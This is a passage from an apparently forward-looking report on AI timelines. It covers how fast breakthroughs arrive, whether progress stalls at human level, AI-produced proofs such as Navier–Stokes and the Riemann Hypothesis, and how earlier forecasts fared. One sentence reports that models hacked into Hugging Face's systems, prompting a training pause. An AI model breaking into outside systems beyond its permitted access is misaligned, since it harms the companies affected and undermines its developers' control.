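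If the first gap is three years and d/s is 2/3, three breakthroughs take 3 + 2 + 1.3, or about 6.3 years, and any number of further ones would arrive within nine years in total. If d/s is 3/2, three breakthroughs take 14.25 years, and the gaps keep growing even though AI keeps making research faster. One year of roughly doubled speed at one company isn't enough to determine which case we are in, because it lets us estimate how much faster research has become but not how much harder the next problems are.

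### What could slow the rate

In many fields, new ideas take more and more work to find. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Output per researcher fell by about 7 percent a year, but chips kept improving because the industry hired more researchers.

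*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that rising difficulty shouldn't slow breakthroughs much, because fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder. The two effects roughly cancel, so advances keep coming at about the same interval. This argument holds as long as research effort can keep growing. It also supports a steady rate better than a rising one, though the post predicts that AI researchers will push the rate up.

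Computing power may be harder to expand than the number of researchers, especially if most of the new researchers are AI agents, which also need computing power. If chipmaking equipment limits the growth of compute, as Todd thinks it could, researchers will have to choose which new ideas to test. Many methods that look promising in small models fail in large ones, so researchers sometimes learn whether an idea works only after an expensive training run.

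Better judgement could make up for some of this, because a good researcher learns more from each experiment. Redwood Research believes that AI systems that used expensive experiments more efficiently than top human experts would speed up research massively. But in early 2026 it thought such judgement was at least several years away at the rate of progress at the time.

Anthropic has considered whether progress might level off, or whether shortages of energy and chips might slow it. The Decoder reports that the company thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth. METR's inside-view assessment is somewhat more informative. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about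 possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in the conclusion.

Companies may also slow down on purpose. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the pace of improvement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

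A pause of a few weeks hardly affects a forecast measured in years, and researchers can presumably keep testing ideas on small models while large training runs are on hold. Amodei's call also had little visible effect at first, since METR estimated a twofold acceleration for October. A lasting agreement would matter much more. If breakthroughs had been arriving at twice the historical rate and companies agreed to halve their research speed, the chance of two breakthroughs within three years would fall from 59 percent to 26 percent.

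## Whether progress would stop at human level

The last step of the extrapolation goes from human-level to superhuman general AI. People who make the argument often treat this step as automatic, and they have good reasons to think that nothing special happens at human level. But today's models learn from human text and checkable answers, and both could run short at about the level of the best humans.

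### Why human level is not a natural limit

A human brain has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts and has a few decades to learn, but a data centre has none of these limits. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has chips for, while each new human expert takes 20 years or more to train. Models also work faster, as the persuasion experiments showed, and learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

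Games are the usual evidence that machines pass through the human range. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, a much stronger player. Chess programs took much longer, about 30 years, to go from ordinary tournament play to beating the world champion. Both kinds of program kept improving past the top of the human range, and the best chess programs are now far stronger than any person. Games are an imperfect comparison, though, because a program can play millions of them and each ends with a definite result, which isn't true of most cognitive work.

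The jagged profile is another reason to doubt that AI would stop exactly at human level. By the time a system reaches human level in its worst subjects, it will probably have been superhuman in its best ones for years. It is less clear that the system would keep improving in its worst subjects.

### Why progress might slow down there

Pretraining penalizes a model by −ln q for each word, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose 60 percent of texts give the wrong year for a battle and 40 percent give the right one. A model that reproduces this split gets an average penalty of 0.67, while a model that gives the right year a probability of 99 percent and the wrong year 1 percent gets 2.77. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards writing what people write, including their mistakes.

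A model trained to imitate people can still outperform them. It has read more than any of them, and if they make different mistakes, its most probable answer may be right even when most of them are wrong. But this kind of averaging can't add an idea that none of them had. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it chose its most probable moves. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them.

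Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, scientists learn their results by running an experiment, while a model must predict those results from only the paper's description of the method. He is right that this training has no built-in limit at human intelligence. But the training pressure to exceed that level is weak, because most words in a paper are much easier to predict than its results.

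Reinforcement learning can reward an answer for being better than anything in the training text, but it needs a way to determine that the answer is better.

### How training against a checker goes beyond the data

The training repeats five steps:

1. Developers give the model a problem whose solution a program can check. Nobody has to know the solution.
2. The model makes many attempts, with some randomness so that they differ.
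3. The program marks each attempt right or wrong.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more probable.
5. Developers move on to problems that were previously too hard.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If each round of training doubles the odds of success, the model will solve the problem about half the time after ten rounds. A harder problem might need two ideas, each as hard to find as the solution to the first problem. The chance of finding both was one in a million before training and is about one in four afterward, so the model can now learn from the harder problem too. The improvement comes from the checker, which picks out rare successes that the model could not have identified reliably by itself.

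DeepMind tested this directly in Go by training one network on expert games and another only on games it played against itself (Silver et al., 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*). The first was better at predicting experts' moves, but the second was beating it within a day. Self-play also keeps the difficulty at a suitable level, because the opponent is always about as strong as the player. In mathematics, developers instead have to find or generate problems that are hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every attempt fails.

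If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. Some researchers therefore suspect that this training mostly makes models better at using abilities they already have. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models without the extra training solved at least as many problems as the trained versions when both got many attempts. But Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for longer, on more varied problems, and it solved some tasks that the original model never solved at any number of attempts they tested. So Yue and colleagues' result may reflect short training runs more than a limit of the method.

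### Work without a quick check

Programs can check a proof or run a test on code in seconds. The table shows how long 1,000 checks would take if done one after another, using assumed times for each kind of work.

| Work | Time for one check | Time for 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Short proof or program | 10 seconds | 3 hours |
| Laboratory experiment | 1 week | 19 years |
| Business strategy | 3 years | 3,000 years |

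A company can run experiments in parallel if it can pay for the laboratories, but it can't test 1,000 business strategies under the same conditions, and one success may just be luck.

A fast but imperfect checker is not enough to train a model past human level. Suppose that people, or another model, grade the answers and accept every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. That works well when the model is usually right. But if the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, as it might be on a problem beyond human ability, about 91 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, and training would mostly reinforce mistakes. A checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer, as with formal proof, therefore matters most when a model tries to go beyond what people know.

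Human graders may also reject an answer because it is better than theirs. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, commentators at first took its 37th move for a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the best moves of the match. If AlphaGo had learned from experts' opinions of its moves, it might have learned not to play that one.

Experimental science is somewhere in between. Experiments eventually show who was right, and old results can be used to check new predictions. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict protein shapes by training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Few fields have a record like that. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that medicine and materials science have no equivalent of the proof assistant Lean, so software can't certify an answer that nobody can explain.

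The main hope for these fields is that skill learned on checkable problems carries over to the rest. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers the possibility that it doesn't, and that models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes a narrower claim. He thinks the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI, which could be true even if the skill doesn't carry over to problems that are hard to check.

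### Results on open problems

Open problems are a better test than contests of whether AI can go beyond human level, because no human has solved them. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68. It had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, where the answers are known.

Nobody who had tried the problems in the set had solved any of them, so the two solutions go beyond what people had managed. The 3 percent is therefore not a sign that progress stops at human level, but the drop does show how much harder it is to find new results than to solve very difficult problems that have known answers.

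Claims of new results also need to be checked for novelty. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. By the end of 2026 the results were much stronger.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether a smooth fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that such a flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium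 Prize problem* (2026). The institute would count a proof of this kind of breakdown as a solution.

OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems, and it solved one, Navier–Stokes. Up to 10,000 agents worked on that problem for 88 hours, and Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million. The Lean code compiles, and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the community seems to agree the proof is correct. Several of his colleagues found the 166-page paper almost unreadable.

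In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a stronger result, a breakdown without any outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The other Hindustan Times article reports that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

#### The 722 manuscripts

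On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took as much, all the problems together took about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, about as many hours as one person works in six years.

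Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's collection had Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) writes that he ran all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent. That check doesn't establish that each one proves what its manuscript claims.

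We can't get a reliable success rate from the release. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. If it did, the results are weaker evidence of how it would do on problems that people care about.

#### The Riemann Hypothesis

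The Riemann Hypothesis can't be dismissed in this way, because mathematicians have cared about it since 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Byrnes had used it as his example of a hard discovery. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code.

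Volunteers verified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, that several separately written programs accepted the proof, and that two independent tools confirmed the theorem it proves is exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. This is about as reliable as checking gets. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

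Claude worked with Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. He says that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, and that he isn't yet expert in those parts of the argument. This is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can contribute mathematics beyond what a leading specialist working with it could do at the time. Mathematicians will need longer to find out whether the proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere.

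#### Whose ideas?

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented progress on long-standing problems. Some of these results may depend on recent human work that the model had access to. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

Unpublished work is harder to trace. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their Navier–Stokes drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release. But according to The Pioneer, the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

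A similar dispute concerns biology. On 23 September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the enzyme system could still be real and interesting, but the discovery would be weak evidence that Claude can go beyond human knowledge, because Claude may have started from what a few humans already knew.

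Programs like Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but they can't determine where its ideas came from. Hassabis's Einstein Test avoids this problem by training the model only on data from before the discovery, but nobody did that in these cases.

### Better answers, faster answers and more copies

People were also close to some of these results. Mathematicians had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 940 pages long and written without AI, although he says it is far from ready. If human proofs were only a few years away, AI found the same answers sooner. That would still be very valuable, but it is different from finding answers people never could.

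The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates these possibilities in *Superintelligence* (2014). His terms appear below with the other definitions in use.

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's speed superintelligence | The same answers, much sooner |
| Bostrom's collective superintelligence | Many minds that together far outperform any existing group |
| Bostrom's quality superintelligence | Much better answers |
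| Aguirre's full AGI | Answers at least as good as top experts' on essentially everything |
| Machines that outperform humans at every task, in the survey of AI researchers | Better answers at a lower cost |
| Superhuman general AI in this report | Clearly better answers than the best humans' on nearly all cognitive work |

If companies had enough chips, they would soon be able to run many copies of a human-level AI, each working faster than a person. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion word fragments, or roughly 100 billion words. One person would need more than 3,000 working years to read them.

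Running many copies of a model can also produce better answers where a good checker exists. If one agent has a 3 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents will solve it. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can then pick out the correct proof, and developers can train the next model on it. Without a checker, somebody has to find the few right answers among thousands of wrong ones, and adding more copies of a model with poor judgement does not improve that judgement.

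A slowdown at human level would therefore probably affect some kinds of work much more than others. There is little reason to expect progress in mathematics and programming to stop there. Strategy and much of experimental science could stay near the level of the best humans for years, since people would struggle to recognise better answers or wait a long time for results. A system limited in this way would not meet this report's definition of superhuman general AI, even if thousands of fast copies did more work than any human organisation.

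## What forecasters conclude, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Current forecasts for advanced general AI run from 2027 to about 2050. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think that AI will probably be able to take over AI research sometime in 2027.

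The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests). Its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. Other forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, and from AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers. Hassabis gave his most recent forecast in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Karpathy gave his a year earlier.

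| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Condition | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The same | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
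| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI that can do everything the human mind can | None stated | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | One system that passes four tests, including a short imitation test and an old video game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including a two-hour imitation test and assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
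| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that does any economically valuable task at human level | None stated | About 2035 |
| AI Impacts | Latest survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
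| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |

The figures in the last two rows are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which makes it look closer than the panel thinks it is. The experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, so a 50 percent chance by 2050 under that condition is only about a 40 percent chance overall.

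In *Broad timelines*, Toby Ord argues for taking a wide range of dates seriously, so his view doesn't fit in a table of single dates. He also expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards.

Some of these forecasts are already old. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason not to treat his dates as precise. Karpathy changed his mind about AI agents within two months of his forecast. He had called them "slop", but after trying newer coding agents he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, as Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. He might give an earlier date for AGI today.

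The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered half a year before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but people who have read the report disagree too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as expected rather than just possible.

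### Why the dates differ by decades

#### The definition

The best evidence that definitions matter is AI Impacts' 2023 survey, whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for machines doing every occupation. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap probably reflects how people react to a question more than what they expect from AI.

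Different definitions don't explain the largest disagreement in the table, though. The AI Futures Project's second definition requires top-expert ability at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's requires better than 90th-percentile ability in every mainly non-physical occupation. These standards are similar, and the AI Futures Project's requires more skill. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will meet its standard before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's medians are around 2050.

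#### The reliability required

A forecaster who starts from time horizons has to choose how long a task AI must complete, and how reliably. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that full automation of coding would need an 80 percent horizon of one year, down from an earlier estimate of three. That is about 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months less if the horizon doubles every four months.

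Naam also thinks the starting point is wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent success. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. A lower starting point alone would therefore delay the forecast by less than two years. Naam's other claim, that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly, matters more. If each doubling took a year, closing the same gap would take five years, and later doublings would be slower too.

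#### The number of breakthroughs

The number of breakthroughs still needed can move a forecast date by decades. If breakthroughs keep arriving every three years on average, two will take about six years and ten will take about 30.

Recent experience has favoured people who think few breakthroughs are still missing. Wiblin points out that in late 2025 many people thought AI agents couldn't do serious work without continual learning or some major change in design. Coding agents then became very useful within a couple of months, although as far as he could tell nobody had made progress on any of those supposed obstacles. He credits more computing power, data and reinforcement learning.

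But useful coding agents are much easier to build than human-level general AI. Wiblin himself thinks AI could still lack original insight and the ability to learn from few examples or cope with very unfamiliar situations, and that these could be hard to train with current methods. For reasons like these, he considers arrival in the mid-2030s a real possibility.

#### The speed-up from AI research

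If AI speeds up research, the remaining advances will arrive sooner. Twenty years of research at the old pace would take ten years at double speed and one year at 20 times the speed. Forecasters who agree on how much work remains can therefore give dates many years apart if they expect different speedups.

It is hard to get from faster coding to faster research. In July, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, to estimate the effect. If researchers spend a share β of their time on coding, and AI multiplies the amount of code they produce by M but helps with nothing else, research output rises by a factor of

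U = M^β

Anthropic reported that each member of staff was shipping eight times as much code as before. With half of their time spent on coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 times as much, because it assumes that extra code can't replace any of the researchers' other work. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that it can replace some, for example when researchers run more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run.

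The effect of full automation is even less certain. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, research might only double in speed, because it would still have to wait for computing power, or it might go 10 or 20 times as fast. He mentions an AI researcher who can now do in an afternoon some things that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago. But better tools seem only to have kept progress steady, perhaps because the problems also got harder.

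The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier because of this input. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in significant part because it assumed a smaller speed-up before full automation. In November 2026 the project moved its dates earlier, mainly because of METR's report. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

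METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9-fold. If AI supplied 80 percent of that increase, AI alone sped up progress about 1.7-fold, which Lifland and colleagues calculate is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Both the 80 percent share and the 1.9-fold estimate are uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, so AI's share is unclear. If total progress has sped up only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, an 80 percent share would mean that AI sped it up 1.24-fold.

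### Changing one input

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple formula for the arrival of an automated coder, which it defines as AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Coding uplift, u, is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The formula assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now u₀, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of u₁, and each doubling takes d months, the wait is

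d × log₂((u₁ − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, estimated that uplift (u) was 2, that u − 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

A second forecaster might agree with everything except the current uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study whose results METR thought were too low. With that value, u − 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings and gives a date of April 2030. The two forecasters' dates then differ by two years only because one thinks AI has doubled programmers' speed and the other thinks it has barely helped them. If Anthropic employees' own estimate of 4 were right, the date would be September 2027.

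For any plausible value of current uplift, the formula gives a date well before 2050. Even if AI made programmers only 0.01 percent faster today, a doubling every five months would produce an automated coder in late 2033. A forecaster who expects AGI around 2050 must therefore think that the doubling will stop or slow drastically, or that reaching AGI will still take a great deal of work after coding is automated.

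There are good reasons to doubt that such growth will continue. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast as it did in the first half of 2026, it would equal the entire world's economic output in early 2028. The AI Futures Project's revenue forecast assumes much slower growth.

The group found that extrapolating from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons gave very similar dates, and Kokotajlo sees this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. I would be more reassured if the methods were independent.

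All three extend growth from the same few years, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60 percent.

### Forecasts that were too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had good reason to be impressed by the programs of the time, since he had helped write one, the Logic Theorist, that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics.

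Simon's mistake was to generalize from some tasks to all of them. His programs used rules of thumb to search through possible steps, which worked on small, exactly defined problems. In larger problems the number of possibilities grew far too quickly, and nobody knew how to give a program the everyday knowledge that most work requires. Solving both problems required new methods and vastly more computing power, and there was too little progress on either in twenty years. Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do, so slow adoption doesn't excuse the forecast.

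Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make deep learning possible, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The forecast was wrong mostly because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Programs became good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with cases that no single program covers. Reliability was also a problem, since programs often did worse on scans from a hospital they hadn't been trained on. Hinton later said he had been talking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

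More recent forecasts have failed by smaller margins. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. Amodei was clearly too early about code in general, but his company, Anthropic, reports that Claude was writing over 80 percent of its merged code by May 2026, about eight months after his deadline.

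Anthropic has also said it expects "powerful AI", which it describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called this unlikely. According to The Indian Express, METR found in November 2026 that human researchers still controlled Anthropic's research, although it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

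### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI at mathematics. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but a Google model scored 50 percent that month. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached a gold-medal score in 2025.

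The institute's forecast also underestimated progress in programming. It predicted a score of 14 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, and models reached 33 percent. The institute has concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2050 median may therefore be too late, though a panel can be too pessimistic about programming contests and still be right about every non-physical occupation.

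Forecasters often made these errors because they extrapolated from methods that were about to change. Those who expected 13 percent on MATH were judging from models that mostly answered without writing out their reasoning, and the 2022 tournament took place before companies used reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

Assessments by people who follow AI closely can go out of date within months. In July 2026 Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't accomplished more in mathematics, and said that the renaissance he had once expected had not arrived, at least not yet. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, and Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were also too low. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to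 speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how AI could automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Because many of its predictions have dates, the project can compare the scenario's pace with what happened.

They found that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, 12 months of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months. By August 2026 their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

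The scenario was right to make automated coding the main story of early 2026. Its predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. China had not merged its AI companies' work into a national project, as far as the authors could tell, and survey results on how much the public cares about AI had not changed as they predicted. The authors graded their own work and dropped some older predictions from the later assessment, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

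In November 2025, after Kokotajlo had moved his own dates later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now doubted it would come this decade. A year later, Kokotajlo was again forecasting an intelligence explosion in 2027. Marcus may still be right about 2027, but Kokotajlo's change of mind was weak support for him because Kokotajlo later reversed it.

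Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years, but the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Many other people also wrote forecasts in 2021, and we hear most about the ones that came true. A good forecast is therefore some evidence of Kokotajlo's skill, but weaker evidence than if someone had picked him out before the result was known.

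### Do benchmarks fall early and jobs late?

These cases suggest that AI passes benchmarks sooner than people expect but takes over whole jobs later than they expect. This is plausible, since benchmarks tend to test work that is easy to check, and most jobs include a lot of work that isn't.

Some recent results fit the pattern well. OpenAI's GDPval tests well-defined tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models beat experienced professionals about 40 percent of the time. By mid-2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time, although by then the graders were AI models. But when Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI kept the café open and managed two baristas, but it also ordered 120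 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. Many cafés run by people fail too, so the loss alone is weak evidence that the AI managed badly.

Employment has changed less than benchmark scores might suggest. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data and finds no widespread job loss since the release of ChatGPT. However, it also finds that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers.

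There are also exceptions. *AI 2027* predicted that models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best reached about 75 percent, so progress on that benchmark was slower than forecast. But according to Wiblin, AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone anticipated, even though it depends on what businesses will pay for.

Selection bias makes the pattern look stronger than it is. AGI doesn't exist yet, so every forecast of its arrival that has already failed must have been too early. A forecast of 2060 could be far too late, but nobody can show this until AGI arrives. Benchmark forecasts look too pessimistic because surprisingly high scores get more news coverage than expected ones.

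The share of forecasts that come true depends on which forecasts are selected. AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the loudest predictions about AI, and by September 2026 only one of the five it had settled had come true. Loud predictions tend to be bold and have close deadlines, so we would expect many to fail. Even if the five were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 0.5 to 72 percent.

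A list of predictions fixed in advance is a fairer test. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Their median estimate for when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students, was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. The best human score was 90. The researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so years earlier. But they expected robots to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, which didn't happen.

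That list is better evidence of a difference between mathematics or writing and physical work than of a difference between benchmarks and jobs. It includes some whole occupations, but the researchers' median dates for these are all still in the future: 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons.
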